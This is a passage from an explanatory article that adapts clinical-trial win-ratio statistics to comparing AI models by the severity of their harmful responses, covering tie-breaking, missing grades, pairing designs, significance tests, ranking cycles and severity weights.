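| With symptom score added | about 6% | 1.38 | 1.35 | 14.9 points |

The tie-breaker lowered the win ratio and raised the win odds. The drug's ratio of wins to losses was lower on symptoms than on deaths and events, which pulled the win ratio down. But many more pairs now had a winner, so the drug's total lead grew. Someone who reads only one of these measures could conclude that the tie-breaker weakened the result or greatly strengthened it, depending on the measure.

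When two model responses are both harmless, the tie has to be broken on something other than harm, and one option is helpfulness. A model that refuses every request does no harm, so it can never lose a pair on severity alone. If helpfulness broke ties, that model would lose most of its harmless ties to a model that answers safely.

But the tie-breaker would then decide most of the pairs. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator breaks every tie by helpfulness, and Model B's response is more helpful in 52% of the tied pairs. Model A, which leads on harm, then wins 49.6% of all pairs and loses 50.4%. A reader who took this for a safety result would be misled, so it would be clearer to report helpfulness separately.

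Evaluators could instead break ties with a finer measure of danger, such as a classifier's estimate of how close a harmless response came to being harmful. This keeps the comparison about safety, but such scores contain random error. Thomsen and colleagues show how this noise can lower the win ratio. If two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages are one point apart, the win ratio is 3.17 when the standard deviation is 1 but 1.76 when it is 2, because the wider spread makes more pairs favor the group with the worse average. In their example of a kidney trial, measurement error alone lowered the win ratio by 9% or 13%, depending on how the analyst estimated each patient's decline. Leaving two harmless responses tied is arguably better than choosing a winner based on noise.

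The choice of tie-breaker also gives researchers a lot of freedom. The investigators in ATTRibute-CM, a trial of the heart drug acoramidis, changed the list of outcomes twice during the trial. Anyone evaluating AI models should at least choose the tie-breaker before seeing the results.

### Requiring a minimum margin

A margin creates more ties by counting a pair as tied unless the difference is large enough to matter. In EMPULSE, a patient won on the symptom score only by improving at least 5 points more than the other patient in the pair.

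Pocock and colleagues note that doctors may want a win to reflect a difference that patients would notice. Statisticians can reply that the method essentially ranks patients from worst outcome to best, which doesn't require a minimum gap. The choice of margin made little difference in EMPULSE. The investigators also tried margins of 2, 10 and 15 points and no margin. Smaller margins gave slightly smaller win ratios and narrower confidence intervals, and the P-value barely changed. Pocock and colleagues suspect the same would be true in other trials, though they are generalizing from one.

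The TRILUMINATE trial used a pass mark instead of a margin. Patients either improved by at least 15 points or didn't, so one who improved by 15 beat one who improved by 14, while patients who improved by 14 and by 0 tied. Pocock and colleagues advise against this because it throws away information.

Two harmless responses are already equal in severity, so a margin affects them only if the evaluator has added a tie-breaking score. The margin can then stop trivial score differences from deciding pairs. Unlike half credit, a margin on the severity levels themselves can change which model comes out ahead. If a win required a gap of at least two levels, a harmless response would tie with a minor failure, and Model A in the worked example would have no wins and 2,000 losses, the same result as if minor failures were not counted at all. McCoy and colleagues raise a related concern for trials, where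 the choice of threshold affects how many pairs are compared on the lower levels and therefore what the final figure measures.

### Pairs with missing grades

The simplest treatment of missing data is to call the affected pairs ties. When Pocock and colleagues did this for EMPULSE, treating pairs with a missing symptom score as tied at that level, the share of ties rose from 6.1% to 18.7%. The win ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.43, with a slightly wider confidence interval. The EMPULSE investigators had instead filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates, an approach that Pocock and colleagues say most people consider more appropriate.

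Li, Lei and Dong (2026), in *Probabilistic Win Ratio Method for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints with Coarsened Outcomes*, propose splitting an unresolved pair into fractions of a win, a loss and a tie. The method has four steps:

1. For each level, fit a statistical model that predicts a patient's outcome from the treatment and the patient's characteristics.
2. Update the prediction with whatever is known, for instance that the patient was alive when they left the trial.
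3. Calculate the probabilities that the pair is a win, a loss or a tie at the top level.
4. Carry only the tie probability down to the next level, and repeat.

For example, a pair might have a 10% chance of a win and an 80% chance of a tie at the top level. If a tie there leaves a 30% chance of a win at the second level, the pair contributes 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.34 of a win. The analyst adds up the fractional wins and losses over all pairs, then divides total wins by total losses.

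Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 150 patients and up to half of the hospital data missing. The ordinary win ratio fell further below the true value as more data went missing, because more pairs counted as ties. Filling in the missing values gave estimates that were too high. The probabilistic version stayed close to the true value and had the smallest average squared error once more than about 20% of the data were missing. The simulated event times followed the same family of curves that one version of the method fits, so this may have been a fairly easy test. On real data from HF-ACTION, a trial of exercise for heart-failure patients, the method gave a win ratio of 1.30 instead of 1.26.

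*Making censored pairs count* (2026) proposes conditional tie weighting, another way to handle patients who drop out. In one simulation with a 24-month horizon, its estimates of the win odds had 62% less variance and slightly less bias than those from an older weighting method.

The probabilistic win ratio still counts two responses graded harmless as a tie, because both outcomes are known. With complete data it equals the ordinary win ratio, so it would matter only if a grade were missing. Suppose Model A's response is harmless and Model B's has no grade, but 8% of B's other responses were minor failures and the rest were harmless. The pair would then count as 0.08 of a win for A and 0.92 of a tie.

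That calculation assumes that the missing response resembles the graded ones. The assumption could easily fail in safety testing, where a judge model may refuse to grade the most dangerous responses. Li and colleagues' method also requires a correct model of the top severity level, but an evaluator who has seen two catastrophic failures, or none, has almost no data to fit it.

A cruder check is to assume that every ungraded response was a catastrophic failure. Suppose five of the 920 Model B responses counted as harmless in the worked example were never graded. Treating all five as catastrophic raises Model A's win ratio only from 1.58 to 1.69. But it also takes Model B from zero catastrophic failures to five, compared with Model A's two, so the missing grades could change which model has more.

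## Which outcomes are paired, and how several models are ranked

The worked example compared every response from Model A with every response from Model B. If both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, the evaluator could instead compare only the two responses to each prompt, which gives 1,000 pairs instead of a million. The two designs measure different things and sometimes produce different winners.

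### What each design measures

Patients in clinical trials rarely receive both treatments. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* uses an example to show why this is a problem. Suppose half of all patients would do well on a drug and half would do well without it. If these are the same patients, the drug makes no difference to anyone. If the two outcomes are independent, a quarter of patients would do better on the drug. The trial data would look the same either way, so they can't show how many patients the drug helps.

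Comparing all pairs avoids the problem by replacing the original question, how many patients the drug helps, with the question of how a random treated patient compares with a random untreated one. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* proposes comparing each patient with the most similar patient in the other group, which is closer to the original question.

In the paper's example of a reversed recommendation, the patients are four men, whom the treatment helps, and two women, whom it harms. Untreated women have the best outcomes and treated women have the worst. Two men and one woman receive the treatment. If the analyst compares men only with men and women only with women, the treatment wins two thirds of the pairs. Comparing every treated patient with every untreated patient gives it only four wins in nine pairs, because both treated men lose to the untreated woman and the treated woman loses to all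 three untreated patients. In larger groups with the same pattern, the two approaches give opposite recommendations whenever women make up between 29% and 50% of the patients.

AI evaluators are in a better position because they can run both models on every prompt. A model may still respond differently each time, so one response per prompt is only a sample of what it might do. But the models normally generate their responses separately, so once the prompt is fixed, an unusually bad response from A doesn't make one from B more or less likely. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* shows that, under this condition, comparing similar patients across treatments gives the same answer as seeing each patient under both treatments. According to the paper, the condition is unlikely to hold for patients, but it holds almost automatically for models run separately.

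The same kind of reversal can happen with three prompts. In this invented example, severity runs from 0 (none) to 3 (catastrophic):

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | B |

A wins 2 to 1 across the same-prompt pairs, but B wins 4 to 3, with 2 ties, across all nine pairs. A's catastrophic response loses one pair in the first comparison and loses to all three of B's responses in the second.

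*Rethinking the Win Ratio* favors comparing similar patients, partly because the overall result is then a simple average of individual patients' results. If all pairs are compared instead, the result for one group of patients depends on who else is in the trial. In an AI evaluation, comparing all pairs would make Model A's score on medical prompts depend partly on how Model B handled prompts about weapons, which seems hard to justify.

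The argument is weaker when failures differ greatly in severity. The paper notes that win measures favour whatever benefits the most people, while an average difference accounts for the size of the benefit. In the three-prompt example, comparing same-prompt pairs favours the only model that had a catastrophic failure. Comparing all pairs gives the more cautious answer here, but evaluators can't rely on it to do so, because it favoured Model A in the worked example despite that model's two catastrophic failures.

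### When the designs disagree

With yes/no grades, the win difference for same-prompt pairs is still the difference between the harm rates, so the two designs always pick the same winner. Severity grades add one more term. If *a* and *b* are the harm rates of Models A and B:

Win difference = (*b* − *a*) + (share of pairs in which both responses did harm) × (A's win difference among those pairs)

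This works because a harmless response beats a harmful one at any severity level, so severity matters only when both responses are harmful. In the three-prompt example, both models have a harm rate of two thirds and the first term is zero. When responses are paired by prompt, both are harmful only on prompt 2, where A wins. Among all pairs, four have two harmful responses, and A wins one, loses two and ties one.

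Such pairs are probably more common among same-prompt pairs than among all pairs, because a prompt that causes one model to fail is often hard for the other too. These shared failures can change the win ratio a lot, even if they barely affect the win difference. Suppose the models in the worked example answered the same 1,000 prompts:

| Design | Wins | Losses | Win ratio | Win difference, in points (95% interval) |
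|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, treated as separate samples | 75,840 | 48,000 | 1.58 | 2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) |
| Same-prompt pairs, no shared failures | 80 | 52 | 1.54 | 2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) |
| Same-prompt pairs, 40 shared minor failures | 40 | 12 | 3.33 | 2.8 (1.4 to 4.2) |

The harm rates are the same in every row. In the last row, both models had a minor failure on the same 40 prompts. Each shared failure counts as one tie, whereas failures on two different prompts would count as one win and one loss. Wins and losses therefore both fall by 40, and their ratio more than doubles. Readers could be badly misled if they compare a same-prompt win ratio from one evaluation with an all-pairs win ratio from another.

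### Testing same-prompt pairs

If neither model tends to be less severe, each untied same-prompt pair is like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With enough untied pairs, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

A z above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the usual 5% level. Matsouaka and Coles (2020), in *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit*, point out that this is McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data. The formula does not use ties. With 40 wins and 12 losses, z is 28 / √52, or 3.9.

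When Pocock and his co-authors introduced the win ratio in 2012, they proposed a slightly different test for matched pairs. It calculates the standard error from the observed share of wins instead of the 50% expected if there were no difference. This standard error is never larger than the correct one and is usually smaller, which makes the evidence look too strong.

Matsouaka and Coles measured the effect by simulating 100,000 samples for each scenario with no true difference. Pocock's test should have given false positives in 5% of samples, but it gave more than that with 100 pairs or fewer. The excess grew as the number of pairs or the share of wins fell. With 200 pairs, the false positive rate was between 5% and 6%. The rate for McNemar's test stayed close to 5% throughout.

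Those simulations had wins in at least 10% of pairs, far more than an evaluator should expect when failures are rare. A thousand prompts might produce only ten untied pairs. Suppose Model A wins nine and loses one. Pocock's test gives a z of 4.2, implying that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 40,000 evaluations. McNemar's test gives a z of 2.5, or about once in 90, and the exact sign test gives about once in 47. If A won all ten pairs, Pocock's standard error would be zero and z could not be calculated.

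Matsouaka and Coles give a textbook rule that the large-sample formula needs at least 20 untied pairs. They still recommend the formula over the exact test, which they consider too cautious. Some excess caution seems acceptable when claiming that one model is safer than another.

A confidence interval for the win difference uses the standard error √((W + L − (W − L)²) / N), where W and L are the shares of pairs won and lost and N is the number of pairs. For the win ratio, the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/wins + 1/losses), where wins and losses are the numbers of pairs won and lost. With 40 wins and 12 losses, the interval for the win ratio runs from 1.7 to 6.4. The second formula fails if there are no losses, and both are unreliable when wins or losses are very few. Matsouaka and Coles recommend combining separate intervals for the shares of wins and losses, a method that worked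 better in small samples.

### Testing all pairs

The million pairs in the worked example come from only 2,000 responses. Each response appears in a thousand pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Putting the 75,840 wins and 48,000 losses into McNemar's formula as if they were would give a z of 79, which is far too large for models that differ by 28 harmful responses.

Statisticians handle this by treating the win difference as a U-statistic, an average over all pairs of observations, and working out the uncertainty from the individual responses:

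1. Give each response a score, which is the share of the other model's responses that it beats minus the share that it loses to.
2. Calculate the variance of the scores for each model, and divide it by that model's number of responses.
3. Add the two results and take the square root to get the standard error of the win difference.

In the worked example, a harmless response from A scores 0.08, because it beats B's 80 minor failures and ties with B's other responses. A minor failure from A scores −0.92 and a catastrophic one scores −1. The standard error is 1.1 points, so z is 2.5 instead of 79.

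The calculation assumes that the two sets of responses are independent samples. When both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator should subtract B's score from A's on each prompt. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 1,000 differences divided by the square root of 1,000. With the 40 shared failures, the interval narrows from 0.6–5.0 points to 1.4–4.2 points, the same as for same-prompt pairs. The extra precision comes from keeping track of the prompts, which an evaluator can do while still using all pairs.

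### Repeated prompts and shared templates

Evaluators often sample several responses to each prompt, or generate many prompts from one template by changing a name or a topic. Responses from the same prompt or template tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than a response to an unrelated prompt.

Fang, Cao and Li (2026), in *Sample Size Determination for Win Statistics in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, deal with a similar problem in trials that assign whole groups, such as a hospital's patients, to one treatment. They add up the scores within each group and calculate the variance between groups. The loss of information depends on the group size and the rank intracluster correlation, which measures how similarly two members of the same group rank among all outcomes. If groups are equal in size, the variance is multiplied by roughly 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation.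 For example, with 20 responses from each of 50 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times that of 1,000 independent responses, so the sample gives about as much information as 345 independent responses.

That formula probably overstates the uncertainty when both models answer prompts from every template, because a hard template then affects both models and much of its effect cancels out. A simpler solution is the cluster bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws templates at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps all of both models' responses to each. The spread of the win difference across these samples gives the confidence interval.

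### Three models can beat each other in a circle

Pairwise comparison doesn't always produce a ranking. Here are three invented models on three prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On same-prompt pairs, A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting, with prompts instead of voters. Comparing all pairs removes the cycle here, because each model has one 0, one 1 and one 2, so every comparison is even.

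But all pairs can produce cycles too. Brunner gives an example with three dice, on which a higher number is better:

- D1: 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 1
- D2: 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3
- D3: 9, 8, 8, 2, 2, 1

Of the 36 possible pairs of faces, D1 beats D2 in 19 and loses in 14. D2 beats D3 by 20 to 15, and D3 beats D1 by 20 to 15. All three dice average 5, so they would tie if ranked by average score.

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle with only four severity levels. Suppose Model A produces five serious failures, Model B three minor and two catastrophic failures, and Model C two harmless responses and three catastrophic failures. Each two-model comparison has 25 pairs. B beats A by 15 to 10, A beats C by 15 to 10, and C beats B by 10 to 9, with six ties.

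Cycles over all pairs are impossible when the models' outcomes are stochastically ordered. Model A is stochastically less severe than Model B if, at every severity level, A has no larger share of outcomes at that level or worse. If we sort 1,000 responses from each model from mildest to most severe, A's response is at least as mild as B's at every position. A therefore does at least as well against B as B would against itself, which is an even split. If A is ahead of B in this order and B is ahead of C, then A is ahead of C, so the results can't form a cycle.

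Brunner's dice are not ordered this way, since D3 has more very low numbers than D2 but also more high ones. The models in the worked example are not ordered this way either, because A has fewer failures but B has fewer catastrophic ones. Stochastic order also does not prevent cycles when models are compared on same-prompt pairs. The three models in the table above have identical sets of outcomes and still form a cycle.

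Cycles over all pairs are much less likely when failures are rare, because the win difference is then almost the same as the difference in harm rates, and ranking models by harm rate can't produce a cycle. If no model's harm rate is above 5%, a cycle would need three models whose harm rates are within half a percentage point of each other. Cycles can arise more easily with same-prompt pairs because the models can fail on the same prompts.

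Brunner also uses the dice to show a problem with comparing models within categories. Suppose a test has three equally large categories of prompts. Model A's outcomes follow D1, D2 and D3 in the three categories, and Model B's follow D2, D3 and D1. A wins every category, with win ratios of 1.36, 1.33 and 1.33, but both models have the same overall distribution of outcomes.

Sessions of different lengths can create a cycle among individual outcomes. Oakes, in *On the Intransitivity of the Win Ratio*, shows this for patients whom a trial follows for different lengths of time. An AI equivalent would be three sessions in which the evaluator compares only the turns that both sessions reached:

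- Session P runs for 20 turns and has a catastrophic failure on turn 15.
- Session Q runs for 20 turns and has a minor failure on turn 2.
- Session R stops after 10 turns and has a minor failure on turn 5.

Q beats P because P had a catastrophic failure. R beats Q because R's minor failure came later. P beats R because P had no failures in its first 10 turns. Oakes calculates that such a cycle occurs in one of every 288 groups of three patients if all orders of events are equally likely. It can't occur if every patient has the same follow-up time, so evaluators can prevent it by comparing sessions of equal length.

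### Giving each model one score

Each model's score is its average win difference against all the other models, called a one-versus-rest average. Ranking the models by this score can't produce a cycle, because each model has a single number.

The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are in the evaluation. In the three-prompt cycle above, each model wins one comparison by a third of the pairs and loses another by a third, so all three score zero. If someone enters Model B twice under different names, A beats both copies of B and loses only to C, so its score rises to +11 points. C loses to both copies and falls to −11, even though neither A nor C has changed. AI developers often release several versions of a model, so this could easily happen in practice.

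The alternative is to compare every model with a common reference. Adding a model then doesn't change the existing scores, but the ranking can depend on which reference is chosen. Brunner suggests comparing each die with a mixture of all three, which makes them equal, and warns that a different reference could give a different result. For example, D1 comes first if the reference is a die with a 4 on every face, while D3 comes first and the other two tie for last if every face is a 7.

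A very safe reference model would make severity grading pointless. If it never fails, another model can't win a pair against it and loses one with every harmful response, whether rude or catastrophic. The win difference is then the negative of the other model's harm rate. A reference that fails at several severity levels would distinguish between models better, but its failures would also be a sample, so chance variation in them would affect every model's score.

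Ranking ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten were equally safe, separate tests at the 5% level would still find about two false differences on average. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents. With a separate 95% interval for each pair, 39 of the 45 comparisons were too close or too uncertain to show that either entry was better by at least two percentage points. With intervals that accounted for all 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

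These were success rates on 500 tasks. Comparing models on rare failures would probably leave even more pairs undecided. Huang also recommends stating which mix of tasks a ranking is meant to represent, since a model may lead only because the test contains many tasks that suit it.

### Four clinical AI tools compared

A blinded study from June 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, shows how one-versus-rest ranking works with real data. It compared three general-purpose models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) with OpenEvidence, a specialized tool for doctors. Its 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence.

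In each comparison, a physician saw a question from their own specialty and answers to it from two randomly chosen systems, in random order and without the systems' names. The physician judged which answer was better, or whether the two were about equal, on accuracy and four other qualities. The researchers included OpenEvidence in more pairs than the other systems, so they reweighted the results to make every pairing of systems count equally.

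These are the accuracy results from physicians who saw the answers without citations:

| System | One-versus-rest win difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | 18.4 to 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.3 to 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −9.5 to 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −29.1 to −13.3 |

The scores add up to zero because every win for one system is a loss for another. GPT-5.5's score therefore means only that physicians more often preferred the alternative, not that its answers were inaccurate. Claude is slightly ahead of Gemini in this table, although Gemini won slightly more of their direct comparisons. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, but they show that a one-versus-rest ranking and a direct comparison can put two systems in different orders.

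To test whether a score differed from zero, the researchers repeatedly swapped the winner and loser of each untied pair at random, much like the coin tosses of the sign test. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, and repeated the analysis by resampling physicians because one physician could grade up to 18 questions.

The study measured preferences, not severity of harm, so a win could mean that one answer was slightly more accurate or that the other contained a dangerous error. Answer length may also have affected the results. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system had a positive accuracy score when its answer was longer.

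OpenEvidence's lead may also be smaller elsewhere. The questions came from its own platform, and OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers were not affiliated with the company. Only 1.8% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted responded. The lead was smaller among physicians who didn't use OpenEvidence, and it fell to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark.

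The researchers mention another study that found the opposite, with general-purpose models rated above specialized tools. It had only 12 graders, who scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, and its questions came from an organization's ChatGPT account. These differences make it hard to say why the results conflict, but in both studies the questions came from the same type of tool that was rated best.

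## How much the severity order counts when failures are rare

The pairwise rule gives catastrophic failures priority in deciding which model wins a pair. This priority is different from a failure's weight, which is how far it moves the final figure.

In the worked example, a catastrophe counts for only slightly more than a minor failure. Model A had 2 catastrophic and 50 minor failures in 1,000 responses, and Model B had 80 minor failures. Each of A's responses is scored by the share of B's responses it beats minus the share it loses to. Turning one of A's harmless responses into a minor failure lowers its score by 1.00, while turning it into a catastrophe lowers it by 1.08. The extra 0.08 comes from B's 80 minor failures, which tie with a minor failure from A but beat a catastrophe. An evaluator who compares single responses is therefore still using weights, and here a catastrophe weighs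 as much as 1.08 minor failures, which presumably nobody would choose on purpose.

### Only pairs with two failures need the severity grades

The earlier formula for the win difference starts from the gap between the harm rates and adds a term for pairs in which both responses did harm, the only pairs where severity matters. If A's harm rate is *a*, B's is *b*, and the two responses in a pair are independent, both do harm in a share *a* × *b* of pairs. So:

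Win difference = (*b* − *a*) + *a* × *b* × *d*

Here *d* is A's win difference among the pairs in which both responses did harm. It lies between −1 and 1, so the severity order cannot change the overall win difference by more than *a* × *b*, which is tiny when both harm rates are small.

A and B both fail in 5.2% × 8% of pairs, or 4,160 of the million. A loses 160 of these and ties the other 4,000. The losses lower its win difference by 0.016 percentage points, from 2.8 to 2.784.

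Making A's failures more severe would not have helped B much. Suppose all 52 of A's failures had been catastrophic, while B's 80 stayed minor. A would still win 75,840 pairs and lose 52,000, for a win ratio of 1.46 and a win difference of 2.4 points, even though about one in 19 of its responses would be catastrophic and none of B's would be.

The formula also shows that, with each harm rate written as one failure in N responses, the severity order can overturn the ranking by harm rate only if the two models' values of N differ by less than 1. Model A fails once in 19.2 responses and Model B once in 12.5, so no grading of their failures could have put B ahead. If one model fails once in 100 responses, the grades can change the verdict only when the other fails between once in 99 and once in 101.

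### The effect shrinks with the square of the harm rate

Two more invented models have the same harm rate, 30% of responses, and differ only in the severity of their failures. The milder one has 5% serious and 25% minor failures, and the harsher one has 15% of each. In 25% × 15% = 3.75% of all pairs, the milder model wins because its failure is minor and the other's is serious. The reverse happens in 5% × 15% = 0.75% of pairs, so the milder model leads by 3 points. The table shows what happens when every failure rate falls tenfold, and then tenfold again.

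| Harm rate of each model | Serious failures, milder and harsher model | Milder model's win difference | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% and 15% | 3 points | 1.14 |
| 3% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 0.03 points | 1.01 |
| 0.3% | 0.05% and 0.15% | 0.0003 points | 1.001 |

In every row, the harsher model produces three times as many serious failures as the other. The gap between the two models' serious-failure rates falls tenfold at each step, from 10 percentage points to 1 to 0.1, but the win difference falls a hundredfold, because it arises only from pairs in which both models fail. In the last row, an evaluator would have no practical chance of telling the models apart by win ratio.

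Comparing harmful responses only with other harmful responses can recover the lost information. In all three rows, the milder model then wins five times as many pairs as it loses. This would be a reasonable supplementary figure, but it can't replace the main comparison because it ignores how often each model fails. A developer could improve a model's figure by making the model rude more often, since the extra minor failures would make serious failures a smaller share of its harmful responses.

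Changing the severity order also made little difference in data from a real trial. Mou, Hummel and Huang (2025), in *Integrating Prioritized and Non-Prioritized Structures in Win Statistics*, reanalysed SPRINT, which assigned 9,361 people at raised cardiovascular risk to intensive or standard blood-pressure treatment. They put cardiovascular death first and heart failure last, and tried all six orders of the three events in between (heart attacks, other acute coronary syndromes and strokes). The win ratio for intensive treatment stayed between 1.319 and 1.324. The order could in principle have mattered, because one of the three events, taken alone, favoured standard treatment, with a win ratio of about 0.8.

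Mou and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the events overlapped. Only 0.29% of participants had two of the three events, and 4.25% had at least one. Overlap between the two patients in a pair probably matters more, because the order can change a pair's result only if both patients had one of these events. At 4.25%, that should happen in about 0.2% of pairs. Death stayed at the top of the order throughout, so the exercise doesn't show what would happen if it moved.

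### Failures on the same prompts

The product *a* × *b* gives the share of pairs in which both models fail only if the two responses fail independently. When both models answer the same prompt, that share can be much larger, up to the lower of the two harm rates.

In the second row of the table, each model fails in 3% of responses. If the models fail independently, both fail in 0.09% of pairs. If they always fail on the same 30 prompts in every 1,000, both fail in 3% of pairs, and the severity grades matter 33 times as often. With the same mix of severities as before, the milder model's lead grows from 0.03 points to 1 point, and its win ratio rises from 1.01 to 5. If half of the failures coincide, the lead is about 0.5 points. When failures overlap like this, the lead is roughly proportional to the harm rate instead of to its square.

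This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a catastrophe still affects only one pair. Suppose all 52 of Model A's failures fall on prompts where Model B also fails. Model A then loses the two pairs with its catastrophes, ties 50 and wins the 28 in which only Model B fails, so it still leads by 2.6 points.

### Comparing batches

A catastrophe counts for more when each comparison covers more responses, because a single catastrophe can make a whole batch lose. Suppose the evaluator collects batches of 500 responses and compares one batch from each model. If only one batch contains a catastrophe, the other batch wins. If both or neither contain one, the batch with fewer minor failures wins.

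If the failure rates of A and B are their true long-run rates, the chance that 500 responses from A contain no catastrophe is 0.998^500, or 36.8%. The other 63.2% of A's batches lose because B never has a catastrophe. When A's batch has no catastrophe, it averages about 25 minor failures against B's 40, so A wins 97% of those pairs. Overall, B wins about 64% of pairs and A about 36%. This is the opposite of the earlier result, although the models, their failures and the severity order are the same.

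| Responses per batch | A wins | B wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 4.8% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| 500 | 36% | 64% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 87% | under 1% |

Moving from single responses to batches of 100 helps A at first. Larger batches reduce the effect of chance on minor failures, where A is better, and most of A's batches still contain no catastrophic failures. B overtakes A at around 310 responses per batch.

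Batch size therefore acts as a weight, but it is harder to interpret than an explicit number. An evaluator who picks it after seeing the data can choose which model wins. Clinical trials have a similar problem with follow-up time. Thomsen and colleagues note that more severe outcomes tend to contribute more to the comparison when follow-up is longer, and they recommend a fixed follow-up period. Evaluators of AI models could similarly fix the batch size in advance, ideally at a size that is meaningful to the model's users. For a clinic that sends about 500 queries a week, a batch of 500 would at least let the evaluator explain the result as how often one model has a better week than the other.

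Batches also need a lot of data, since 1,000 responses from each model make only two separate batches of 500. Drawing many random batches from the same responses would add no evidence about how often A fails catastrophically. About 75% of the batches from A would contain a catastrophe, but it would always be one or both of the same two responses.

In the extreme case, one batch holds the whole evaluation, so there is only one pair to compare. The model with fewer catastrophes wins. Serious failures break a tie, then minor ones. This is a strict severity-first ranking, which is probably what many people expect from a severity-ordered method. B wins here because it had no catastrophes and the other model had two. The evaluator could have seen this from the failure counts alone, and a single win doesn't show how easily chance could have produced it.

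### The weight at which the verdict changes

Weighted mean harm makes the trade-off explicit by giving a minor failure a weight of 1 and a catastrophe a weight of *w*. In 1,000 responses, Model A's total harm is 50 + 2*w* and Model B's is 80, so B is better when *w* is above 15.

Evaluators could report this break-even weight instead of choosing a weight. People may disagree about whether helping with a mass-casualty attack is a thousand or a million times worse than a rude reply, but both weights are well above 15, so both groups would choose B. The disagreement affects the choice only when the break-even weight falls within the range people defend.

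The figure of 15 is uncertain because it depends on only two observed catastrophes. The 95% interval for the expected count runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. Even if every other rate were known exactly, the break-even weight could be anywhere from 4 to 124, which is still far below a million.

Another option is to keep the pairs but weight each win or loss by the severity level that decided it. A's win difference was −0.2 points at the catastrophic level and +2.984 points at the minor level, so the two cancel out when a catastrophe counts as much as 14.9 minor failures. This is almost the same break-even weight as before because, when failures are rare, the win difference at each level is close to the difference in the models' failure rates at that level. Adding up the weighted wins and losses therefore gives nearly the same answer as comparing weighted averages.

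If each pair instead counts for the difference between its two responses' weights, the match is exact, because the average difference over all pairs equals the difference between the two models' average weights. So an evaluator who compares single responses and adds weights to make catastrophes count gets the same result as comparing weighted mean harm, but with more arithmetic.

### Strict priority or explicit weights

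The best argument for strict priority, applied to large batches or the whole evaluation, is that it rules out some bad trades. Under a weighted mean, a developer can always offset more catastrophes with fewer minor failures. If a catastrophe weighs as much as 1,000 minor failures, cutting the rate of minor failures from 8% to 3% offsets one additional catastrophe in every 20,000 responses. A higher weight would allow fewer additional catastrophes, but any finite weight allows some. Strict priority also avoids the need to agree on weights.

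The best argument against the severity order is that a trivial difference at the top level can decide the result. Thomsen and colleagues give an extreme example of a trial in which every patient in the comparison group dies slightly earlier than those on the new treatment, but every patient on the new treatment suffers a severe non-fatal event that nobody in the comparison group has. The new treatment wins every pair. They add that conventional composite endpoints would have similar trouble with these data.

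Rare failures make this worse because differences at the top level are then small and noisy. Suppose two models each answer a million prompts. The first has 3 catastrophic and 100 serious failures, and the second has 2 catastrophic and 5,000 serious failures. A severity-first ranking puts the second model ahead. But five catastrophic failures can't split evenly, so one model had to come out ahead at that level even if both were equally prone to catastrophe. The ranking ignores the second model's 4,900 additional serious failures, which are much better evidence of a real difference.

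A weighted mean would count the serious failures. If a serious failure has a weight of 10 and a catastrophe 1,000, the first model's total is 4,000 and the second's is 52,000. The second model comes out ahead only if a catastrophe weighs more than 4,900 serious failures. Reasonable people could believe that, but they would then be relying on a difference of one catastrophe, and the weighted mean would be just as noisy as the strict ranking.

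Explicit weights seem better for comparing minor and serious failures, where most people accept that some number of minor failures is as bad as one serious failure. For catastrophes that could kill thousands, the choice between strict priority and a very large weight hardly affects the result. The bigger problem with either method is that so few catastrophes are observed.

### Methods between the two

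Statisticians have recently proposed win statistics that relax strict priority. Li (2026), in *A Continuous-Weighted Win Ratio for Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, a working paper from August, lets the second outcome influence a pair when the first is close to a tie. For two outcomes, each pair gets this score:

Score = (1 − *w*) × (result on the first outcome) + *w* × (result on the second outcome)

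Each result is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The weight *w* is 1 when the first outcome is exactly tied and falls towards 0 as the gap on it grows. One version uses *w* = exp(−gap² / 2τ²), where the analyst chooses τ. The first outcome has almost strict priority when τ is small, and the second decides more often as τ grows. The final figure is the average score over all pairs and can be interpreted like a win difference.

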